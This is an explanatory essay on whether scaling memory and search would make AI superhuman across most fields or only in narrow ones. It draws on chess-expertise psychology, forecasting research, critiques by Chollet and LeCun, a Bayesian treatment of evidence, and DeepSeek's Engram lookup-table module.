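# Does scaling memory and search make AI superhuman broadly or only in narrow tasks?

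## Background: memory, search and superhuman performance

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can improve at a task by storing more information, finding the relevant parts more reliably, or considering more possible answers before choosing one. Larger computers and more data help with all three. Researchers disagree about whether enough memory and search could make a system better than human experts in most intellectual fields at about the same time, or only in fields where data are plentiful or answers are easy to check.

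AI programs range from narrow to broad. At one end, Stockfish plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else. At the other, language models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry, Portuguese grammar and hundreds of other subjects, though the quality varies by subject. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) drew a similar contrast between a system that writes bedtime stories and another that beats anyone at the board game Go, at a time when no single system did both.

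### How a language model stores, retrieves and searches

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually to bring the predictions closer to real text. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

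Reading text as tokens can give a model different strengths from a person's. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that turning text into tokens loses information, and connect this with models' trouble with spelling. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system with the range of a human mind.) A model may summarise a long contract well and still make mistakes about the letters in a word, because it does not receive the letters one by one.

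Memory here means any information a system keeps for later use. It can be stored in the model's weights, in an external store such as a collection of documents, or in notes the system makes during a task. Notes matter because a long task can exceed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Retrieval means finding the stored items relevant to the current problem. It therefore includes looking something up on the internet, although people usually call that search.

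Search here means generating and comparing many candidate moves, answers or plans before choosing one. A chess program searches by trying out moves and replies. A language model can search by writing fifty solutions to the same problem, or by writing one long solution in which it tries an approach, drops it and starts another. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k overstates the performance of a system that can't pick out the correct attempt, so search also needs a checker, a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. Chess has its rules, software has test suites and mathematics has programs that verify proofs, but business plans have no comparable checker.

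Engineers usually wrap a model in software called a harness, which gives it tools, notes and a record of earlier steps. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, built one with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and used written files to carry information between working sessions. Much of a system's memory and search can therefore lie outside the model. This division changes over time because, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains, a harness is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and these become outdated. For example, the company's engineers had added resets of the context window because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks early as the window filled up. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* also questions the common assumption that memory needs retrieval software around the model, and favours letting the model keep its own notes.

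Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark loses its value if its questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes memorized answers look like the result of reasoning.

### What chess masters remember

The idea that expertise consists of stored patterns plus search is older than language models. It comes from psychology, especially the study of chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters could look at a position for a few seconds and rebuild it almost perfectly from memory, while weaker players could not. The researcher Kaj Sotala later based a forecast about AI on this literature.

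Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first try, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon also tested boards with the pieces placed at random. On those boards the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner did on real positions.

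A generally better memory would have helped on both kinds of board. To find out what the master had instead, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between one piece and the next. Players placed pieces in bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds, and the pieces within a burst tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour. Chase and Simon called each such group a chunk. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types, such as chains of pawns or the usual arrangement around a castled king. The master also recalled more chunks per middle-game position than the beginner, about 7.7 compared with 5.3. This did not fit the theory that short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, which predicts that the master would recall larger chunks but no more of them than the other players.

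The experiment tested only one player at each level, so it missed a small effect. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed later experiments and found that strong players generally keep some advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one than on real positions. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes the difference as slight but robust. The chunking theory can explain this advantage, which remains tied to chess, because a scrambled board still contains a few small patterns by chance.

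How well a memory works depends on its organisation as well as on how many patterns it stores. In *Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV*, Richman, Staszewski and Simon (1995) modelled the memory of a volunteer, DD, who practised almost daily for more than three years. After about 865 sessions, DD could repeat up to 104 digits presented at roughly one per second, where most people manage about seven. DD interpreted groups of digits as running times or ages and placed them in a retrieval structure, a framework of empty slots learned in advance, like the rooms of an imagined building. In their model, learning to recognise a new pattern takes five seconds or more, but filling an existing slot takes a fraction of a second.

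### Recognition or look-ahead

Choosing a good chess move is a different skill from remembering a position, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether choosing well depends mainly on recognising patterns or on looking ahead. Chase and Simon leaned towards recognition, citing de Groot's finding that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but spend their time on better ones.

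Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) provided further support. It reported that a top grandmaster who played about half a dozen grandmasters at once performed only slightly worse than in tournaments. Because simultaneous play leaves little time for look-ahead, Gobet and Simon attributed most of the player's skill to recognition. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a very strong player may calculate a good deal in a few seconds.

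The psychologist Dennis Holding criticised the chunking theory and offered an alternative that gave search the larger role. In their reply, *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon argued that search depends on pattern recognition. Gobet (1997), in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, explained how this could work. Large stored patterns with open slots, called templates, let a player take in new information quickly and search through kinds of position as well as single moves. On this view, the two sides were describing parts of one process.

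The dispute was hard to settle using chess, because no model predicted individual players' moves well enough to show how far ahead the players looked. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) instead used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

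The researchers wrote a program that plays the way people seem to. It gives each position a quick score by counting features such as partly completed rows, follows the most promising line of moves, discards weak branches and sometimes overlooks a feature at random. They then adjusted the program to match each person's moves and used it to estimate that person's planning depth, the length of the best line of play in the program's search.

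Thirty people played over five sessions and gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Deeper planning accounted for an estimated 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46, while slightly worse scoring of positions subtracted about seven. These estimates have wide margins of error and add up to less than the total gain. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version. These users started with a poorer sense of which features mattered, and that improved too.

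When van Opheusden and colleagues gave players more time per move, the players planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more. In a separate memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the very features the program relies on. The researchers suggest that better recognition lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

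Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, a comment on the study, accept that players searched more deeply as they improved, but describe the game as novel and "relatively simple". Stored patterns are of little use in a game with only a handful of relevant features, whereas a chess master has spent years collecting them. Van Opheusden and colleagues also expect expertise in chess or Go to involve features that players can learn only through long experience or teaching. Deep search does not come naturally to beginners either. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) models newcomers to a game as looking ahead quickly and shallowly, and contrasts them with a simulated expert who searches about five moves deep.

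The human evidence suggests that experts use both memory and search, in proportions that depend on the task. It gives some support to the expectation that AI will be superhuman only in narrow tasks, because patterns learned from chess help mainly with chess, which suggests that each field needs its own data. It also gives some support to the expectation that AI will be superhuman broadly, because a person has time to master only one or two fields and a computer may not have that limit.

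### Superhuman compared with whom?

Calling a system superhuman means little without a comparison group. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The choice of group can determine whether a system counts as superhuman. A program that translates Portuguese contracts would beat nearly everyone in a sample of the British public, because few of them could attempt the task, but it might rank in the middle among professional translators.

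The task also needs care, because a system can do worse in use than in a test. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, since few users could write the prompts needed to get its best pictures.

A comparison with humans should also state the budget, because with search a developer can often get a better result by paying for more attempts. Time matters too, since a system that needs six hours to fix a software bug is much less useful than one that needs a minute. The budget should also include tools. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use, provided that the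 human participants get the same tools. A usable definition is therefore that a system is superhuman if it does better than a stated human group on a stated task, within stated limits of time and cost.

### Depth, breadth and the two outcomes

Morris and colleagues separate how well a system performs from how widely it does so. Performance, or depth, is its standing against skilled people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Their scheme crosses the two, with these placements from 2023 above a level zero for systems without AI:

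| Level | Human reference point | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
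| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The placements are out of date, but the distinction is still useful. A general system's level depends on its performance on most tasks, so one rated "Competent" overall may be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people's performance also varies across tasks.

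The scheme has only two degrees of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), where they propose five levels of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

From here on, the broad outcome means that memory and search, when scaled, pass human experts in most intellectual fields at roughly the same time. The narrow outcome means that they pass human experts only where data are abundant or answers are easy to check. Both outcomes concern what causes the performance as well as how high it is. Morris and colleagues classify systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. A system could therefore reach the bottom right-hand cell of the table by a different method, which would not show whether scaling memory and search leads to the broad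 or the narrow outcome.

Researchers often call AI performance jagged when it is far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. Jaggedness does not settle whether a system is broadly superhuman. A system might outdo specialists in law, medicine and engineering and still misspell words, and most people would call that broad. Evidence of transfer, meaning improvement on tasks other than those a system trained on, would tell us more, because it would show that gains in one field can extend to others without separate training in each.

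Intermediate outcomes are also possible. AI might surpass experts in every field that leaves a large written record but fall short in fields that people learn by apprenticeship. Or it might surpass them first in fields where answers are easy to check and in the rest a decade later. During that decade, AI would appear to be superhuman only in narrow tasks.

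## The arguments for a broad outcome and for a narrow one

An early argument for the broad outcome comes from the psychology of expertise. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) asked how far and how easily AI could surpass people. AI research had no theory that could answer either question, so Sotala turned to what psychologists know about human experts. *Physica Scripta* published a revised version in 2017, before large language models existed.

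### Sotala's argument from human expertise

Sotala divides expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations, drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied firefighters. A commander who recognises a typical garage fire knows at once what to watch for and what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, the commander has to imagine the results of different actions, such as whether a harness attached in a particular place would injure a trapped person. Even then, stored patterns determine which factors the commander thinks of. Recognising a pattern is a form of retrieval, and imagining several courses of action before choosing one is a form of search.

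The next step in the argument is that a machine could extend both. Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to stop at about three causes and six steps, and suspected that the limit comes from working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Computer models already handle thousands of variables. An AI system could also pursue several lines of inquiry at once and combine the results, whereas a person who researches one can lose track of the overall problem.

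As evidence that this would help, Sotala cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Its best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. On a scale where zero is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, they averaged 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were better than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, which ranged from North Korean missiles to Greek membership of the European Union. One superforecaster, asked whether tests of Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, first read about whether it would still be detectable after so many years, then listed the ways it could have got into them.

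The superforecasters' method works on subjects as different as missiles, treaties and polonium, and the broad outcome requires that kind of generality. But the tournament does not show how much considering extra possibilities contributed to their accuracy, since superforecasters differ from other people in many ways. Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than other forecasters, and concludes that considering even slightly more may improve forecasts.

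A machine would also need to learn the patterns in each field, and Sotala stresses that this takes feedback. People who practise without finding out whether they were right do not improve. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, including weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters, and others in which they perform badly, including court judges, stockbrokers and parole officers. The first group repeats similar tasks and soon sees the results. Sotala argues that records can supply feedback. Chess students improve by predicting each move of a grandmaster's game before looking at it, and a machine could do the same with scientific papers and online conversations, though physics would probably still need new experiments.

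Language models also learn by prediction, so Sotala's forecast has held up on this point. But a record shows what someone did, which may have been wrong. A system that learned to perfectly predict the decisions in the enormous records of courts and stockbrokers would also reproduce the errors, unless it had another source of information about which decisions turned out badly.

### The limits Sotala concedes

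Some things are nearly impossible for anyone to predict. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow with every day of a forecast, and forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. Sotala also reports psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. More memory and search would help little in fields where the necessary information does not exist.

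Sotala replies that people are probably not close to these limits. The size of the birth canal and the energy needs of the brain restrict human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if the benefits of further intelligence ran out at the same point. The benefits do not seem to run out within the human range. In a long-running American study of exceptionally able young people, 32 percent of the top quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20 percent of the bottom quarter and about 1 percent of the general population. Fields can also become more predictable as methods improve, as happened in weather forecasting.

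More importantly, Sotala also concedes that human working memory is unlike a computer's, so adding storage would not necessarily enlarge it. Differences in working memory between people may reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which is closer to a software problem. On this argument, superhuman performance depends on better methods as well as larger machines.

In the 2016 preprint, Sotala found it plausible that AI could become a dominant power within days or weeks. In the journal version, Sotala concluded more cautiously that there was "a reasonable chance" of AI substantially outperforming people in many domains, at a speed that would depend on progress in hardware and algorithms. Even the preprint's stronger argument shows only that a machine could pass people in many fields, and gives little reason to expect this in most of them at roughly the same time.

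### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives three reasons why language models can outperform people even though they learn largely from human writing. People's answers vary at random, so a system that gives the average answer avoids much of the error. People also write mostly about what they know, so a system that predicts the typical answer to a question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. Finally, the system may start from better assumptions than people do, and so notice a cycle in astronomical records that astronomers had missed.

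People can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on human ratings of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 70 percent of the time. The human writers may have been aiming at something different, which weakens the comparison. Still, the method provides a way to judge what a search produces in a field with no formal test of quality, although it will miss whatever the raters miss.

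A system can also combine what different people know. Cunningham shows this with a linear model, in which each feature of a question either adds a fixed weight to the answer or subtracts it. As an invented example, suppose that a field's yield depends on soil, drainage and seed. One farmer has seen a field with all three good, which yielded 8, and another with only the drainage bad, which yielded 4. Changing drainage from good to bad lowers the yield by twice its weight, so its weight is 2. A second farmer has seen yields of 8 with everything good and 6 with only the seed bad, so the weight of seed is 1. Neither farmer can calculate the yield with good soil but bad drainage and seed, but a system that reads both farmers' notes can. The weight of soil must be 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, so the yield will be 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

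How impressive this is depends on which of Cunningham's four standards is used: a system can make smaller errors than people make on average, than the average of everyone's answers, than the best single person, or than the best person on each question. Averaging and pooling can meet the first three. A system can meet the fourth only by combining knowledge, as in the farming example, by starting from better assumptions, or by using judgements that people cannot put into words. The broad outcome comes close to the fourth standard, because it requires a system to beat hydrologists at hydrology and entomologists at entomology.

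Imitation can also make a system worse than people. If experts write down only some of what they know, a system that learns from their writing will generally do worse than they do on tasks that need the rest. If people write confidently about subjects they don't understand, the system learns a blend of good and bad answers. On long tasks, one mistake can put an imitator in a situation no expert ever faced, where it is likely to make another. Cunningham found little clear evidence in 2023 of superhuman performance through imitation, but many benchmarks treated human answers as correct, so they could not have detected it.

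### A task that needs three fields

Knowing several subjects fairly well can matter more than knowing one very well. For example, judging whether a contaminated site is suitable for housing takes chemistry, planning law and construction costing. Suppose a specialist in one of these has a 0.9 chance of getting that part right and a 0.3 chance on each of the others, while an AI system has a 0.7 chance on each part. If the whole answer fails when any part does, and the parts are independent, the specialist succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.08, and the system with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The system is about four times as likely to succeed, even though a specialist in any one of the subjects would do better on that part.

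One serious weakness can cancel a wide range of moderate strengths. If the system reads site plans badly and its chance on the costing falls to 0.05, its overall chance becomes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.02, well below the specialist's. With the other two chances at 0.7, the system stays ahead only if its chance on the costing exceeds about 0.17.

Organisations seldom give such a task to one person. Three specialists who each handle their own part would succeed with probability 0.73, and the system would do better only if misunderstandings between them ruined more than half of those successes. Whether the system counts as superhuman depends on whether it is compared with one person or a team.

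### Chollet: skill can be bought with data

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that high performance alone does not show that a system is intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, a developer could make a system that is very good at any number of tasks but has almost no ability to handle new ones.

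Two students may get the same exam mark even if one needed ten practice papers and the other needed ten thousand, but the difference between them will show when the syllabus changes. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests follow this reasoning by using puzzles meant to be unlike anything a system has practised.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, questions whether efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. A more direct reply to Chollet is that a client who wants a good contract does not care how many examples the system needed to learn to write one. If developers can give systems skill in most fields by scaling memory and search, the broad outcome could occur without much intelligence in Chollet's sense.

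That reply assumes that enough data can be obtained. It works for contracts, which exist in large numbers, but less well for a new disease, an unusual merger or a machine that few people know how to repair. Chollet's distinction is therefore most useful for predicting where skill that depends on plentiful data will fall short.

### LeCun: retrieval without invention

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that language models can do much more than retrieve. In Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), he said that scaled-up language models might come to answer almost any reasonable question, so that using one would feel like having someone with a PhD at hand. But he said it would actually be a system with "gigantic memory and retrieval ability" that could not invent solutions to new problems.

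According to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a pure language model produces one token after another and never searches through possible solutions. Developers can make it write many answers and use a second network to pick the best, but LeCun considers this a very primitive kind of search. He thinks people search among mental models of a situation without putting each possibility into words. He also argues that developers cannot train a model for every question, so there will always be many unusual questions on which the model suddenly looks stupid. LeCun objects to this method, but he does not doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain.

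Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun still regarded language models as a dead end in July 2026, having left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from late November, gives his calculation that a four-year-old has taken in about 100 terabytes through the eyes, at 2 megabytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, which is about as much data as the text used to train a large model. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains. Much of what a child sees is nearly the same from one second to the next, and children who are blind from birth also learn to reason. The argument also applies only to systems that train on text alone.

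Mathematics provides the best reply to the claim about invention. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. No library contained this proof, so nobody could have retrieved it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list other AI results from the same year, including OpenAI's October release of hundreds of solutions to open questions.

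LeCun can answer that these systems are more than pure language models, and he has said that a system can rate its own output by running programs and checking proofs. With that answer, his theory still holds, but only for pure language models, which fewer and fewer people use. The remaining objection concerns fields where output can't be checked this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". This alarms Yudkowsky because it includes improving AI, but his description also comes close to defining the narrow outcome.

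Two other objections limit what follows from the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, so the achievement belongs to a person and a machine together. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that this one does not. The theorem is still proved, but their objection suggests that even in mathematics a checker tests only part of what experts value.

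### Does a general system have to be mediocre?

LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no single learning method works best on every possible problem. The paper argues that a system that uses all its capacity on one task should usually beat one that spreads the same capacity over many. It also argues that people are specialists. Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are worse, and an ordinary computer program beats him easily.

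Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk argue that brains are extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data a brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both points can be true whether the outcome is broad or narrow. The theorems concern all possible problems, most of which nobody will want to solve. Lawyers, engineers and doctors all work on problems that involve language, arithmetic, and cause and effect, so a system suited to one of these professions is already partly suited to the others. A developer can also increase the system's total capacity instead of dividing a fixed amount among tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise specialisation, but they also want AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important, which is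 a broad goal.

### Kilov: an archipelago of experts

The contrast between narrow machines and general people may be wrong. The researchers David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell think intelligence consists in solving many problems with a few general ideas. Kilov (2026) argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human expertise would not qualify as intelligence by this standard.

In one experiment, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the story came as part of a memory task, only three of 15 found the solution. In another experiment, 76 percent found all or part of the solution when told that the story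 was a hint.

Experts do not transfer their skills easily either. Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices with a new tax law. These experts depend on patterns from one kind of situation, like chess masters who lose most of their advantage on scrambled boards.

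Kilov concludes that an "archipelago of experts", made up of millions of specialised modules, could count as general intelligence even if no principle united them. He also cites research suggesting that creative people succeed by producing many ideas and keeping the few good ones. If so, LeCun may be too quick to dismiss systems that write many answers and pick one, although somebody still has to recognise the good answer.

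The evidence Sotala collected suggests that this picture leaves out a general ability to learn. General mental ability predicts how well people do at school and at work, and how much they gain from experience on the job. A neurologist may be a poor cardiologist today, but would probably learn cardiology faster than most people. Skills can therefore be narrow while the ability to acquire them is broad. An archipelago would have only the skills, so it would need new data whenever the tax law changed. It would also have trouble with tasks that fall between its skills, such as the contaminated site.

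The broad and narrow outcomes can overlap. If developers collected plentiful data for nearly every field, a system could surpass experts in most of them while still depending on data for each. Its results would look broad but come from many narrow skills.

### What each outcome predicts

These arguments can be tested where their predictions differ. If memory and search give a system methods it can reuse, its performance should hold up when it has no stored material for a field or no checker. If they mainly give it material for each field, its performance should fall under those conditions.

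| Kind of evidence | Expected if the outcome is broad | Expected if the outcome is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Removing memory | The system loses facts but can still solve problems when given the facts again | Problem-solving in the field falls along with the stored examples |
| Rarity of data | Performance falls slowly and stays above that of experts in rare subjects | Performance falls steeply and drops below that of experts |
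| Search without a checker | Longer search keeps improving the answer the system chooses | Some attempts are better, but the system cannot tell which |
| Transfer | Training in one field helps in distant ones | Training helps in the same field and its close neighbours |
| Unfamiliar problems | The system does about as well as experts who are also new to them | The system falls well behind those experts |
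| Level relative to humans | It passes experts in most fields within a short period | It passes them years earlier where data or checks are cheap |

Each kind of evidence can be misread. Removing memory will do some harm under either outcome, so a study should test whether the system recovers when it gets the facts back. If removal did no harm, that would count against both outcomes, since memory helps cause the performance in both. Rare subjects may also be harder, so a study should compare the system with specialists in those subjects as well as with its own results in other subjects.

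The test of search is complicated by a model's ability to judge its own work. A system that has learned what good legal arguments look like can roughly check its own, and may improve for a while before the gains stop. For transfer, the important thing is how different the new task is from the ones practised. It would be surprising if practice in algebra helped with negotiating a lease, but not if it helped with physics. It is hard to guarantee that a task is unfamiliar, because nobody can read trillions of tokens of training data to look for something similar. A system's level relative to humans is the easiest of the six to observe and perhaps the easiest to misread, because a system with many separate superhuman skills would score as broad on this measure but fail on transfer.

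### How much one result can tell

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone starts out thinking the broad and narrow outcomes equally likely, and an AI system then sets a record in a field where results are easy to check, such as mathematics. If the probability of such a record is 0.9 under the broad outcome and 0.8 under the narrow one, the record multiplies the odds of the broad outcome by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, which raises its probability from 50 to about 53 percent. Even if the record is one of the great achievements of the century, it is weak evidence for the broad outcome because it was almost as likely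 under the narrow one.

Suppose instead that the system matches experts on a varied set of tasks that are new to both and whose answers are not easy to check. The probability of this result might be 0.6 if the outcome is broad and 0.15 if it is narrow. The ratio is now 4, and the probability of the broad outcome rises to 80 percent.

With the same numbers, a failure in mathematics would have been stronger evidence than the success was. The ratio for a failure is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5, which would lower the probability of the broad outcome to about 33 percent. Ten independent records would multiply the odds of the broad outcome by about 3.2, but ten records in mathematics would raise the odds by less, because one improvement in search can produce all ten.

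The stronger result also depends more on the tasks being new. If the training data might have contained close copies of the supposedly new tasks, success becomes more likely under the narrow outcome as well. Raising that probability from 0.15 to 0.4 cuts the ratio from 4 to 1.5 and lowers the probability of the broad outcome from 80 percent to 60 percent.

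## Enlarging a model's memory, inside its weights and outside them

A developer can give a language model more memory by adding storage to its weights or by connecting it to an external store of documents. Either method can cost much less than training a larger model, so if stored information were enough for expert performance, developers could cheaply extend that performance to many fields. Researchers have tested how much each method helps, and whether it improves reasoning or only the recall of facts.

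### Engram, a lookup table inside the model

A standard language model has no separate place for facts. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that this wastes computation on things a model could look up. Their example is "Diana, Princess of Wales". Earlier researchers had translated a model's hidden state at the word "Wales" into plain text, layer by layer. It stood for a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, for the title of the Prince of Wales's wife by the fifth, and for Diana only in the sixth.

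In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Engram, a module that looks up short phrases in a table. At each position in the text, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, treating trivial variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same. There are far too many possible sequences to give each its own row, so a hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule, turns each sequence into a row number.

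Unrelated sequences sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions, each with its own table, for each sequence length. Two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. Every row holds a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Engram joins the 16 vectors it finds into one long vector, *e*.

This vector depends only on the phrase. The words "Milky Way" would retrieve the same vector in a text about galaxies as in one about chocolate bars. A gate therefore sets how much of the vector to use. Engram multiplies *e* by two learned matrices to produce a key, *k*, and a value, *v*, and then compares the key with the current hidden state, *h*:

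gate = σ( norm(*h*) · norm(*k*) / √*d* )

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, *d* is the number of entries, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A score of 2 inside the brackets gives a gate of about 0.88, letting most of the value through, while a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Engram multiplies *v* by the gate, mixes in the results from a few earlier tokens, and adds the total to the hidden state. In the trained model, the gate tended to open at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

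The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can work them out in advance and fetch the rows while it runs earlier layers. The table can then sit in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on AI chips. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters (weights) slowed a model of 8 billion parameters by less than 3 percent.

### What the table improves

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token, so most of its parameters are idle at any moment. They trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Each had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them per token. The first had 72 experts, while the second had 55 and replaced the other 17 with an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters. A third model had 55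 experts and a table of 18.5 billion parameters, which made it larger without adding computation per token.

| Benchmark | What it tests | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Facts about people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
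| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Replacing experts with the smaller table raised scores by 3.0 points on MMLU, 5.0 on BBH and 2.4 on MATH. (The abstract gives 3.4 for MMLU, but the detailed results show that this figure is for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.) The gains in trivia were smaller, which is surprising for a memory module. This is probably because ordinary weights also store facts, so the table stored facts that the replaced experts would have stored.

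An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this explanation. When they suppressed the table's output in the trained model and changed nothing else, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its former performance on tests of factual knowledge, with the largest drop on TriviaQA. It kept 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension.

The passage in a reading test supplies the facts, so the model was in much the same position as a system that loses its memory and then gets the facts back. It mostly kept its ability to use them, as we would expect under the broad outcome. But understanding a passage takes less problem-solving than an engineer's or a lawyer's work. Removing the table is also less informative about mathematics and logic, because the model never trained without it, and the sudden change adds noise to results on tasks that mix several abilities. Cheng and colleagues therefore concentrate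 on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, where the effect was clearest.

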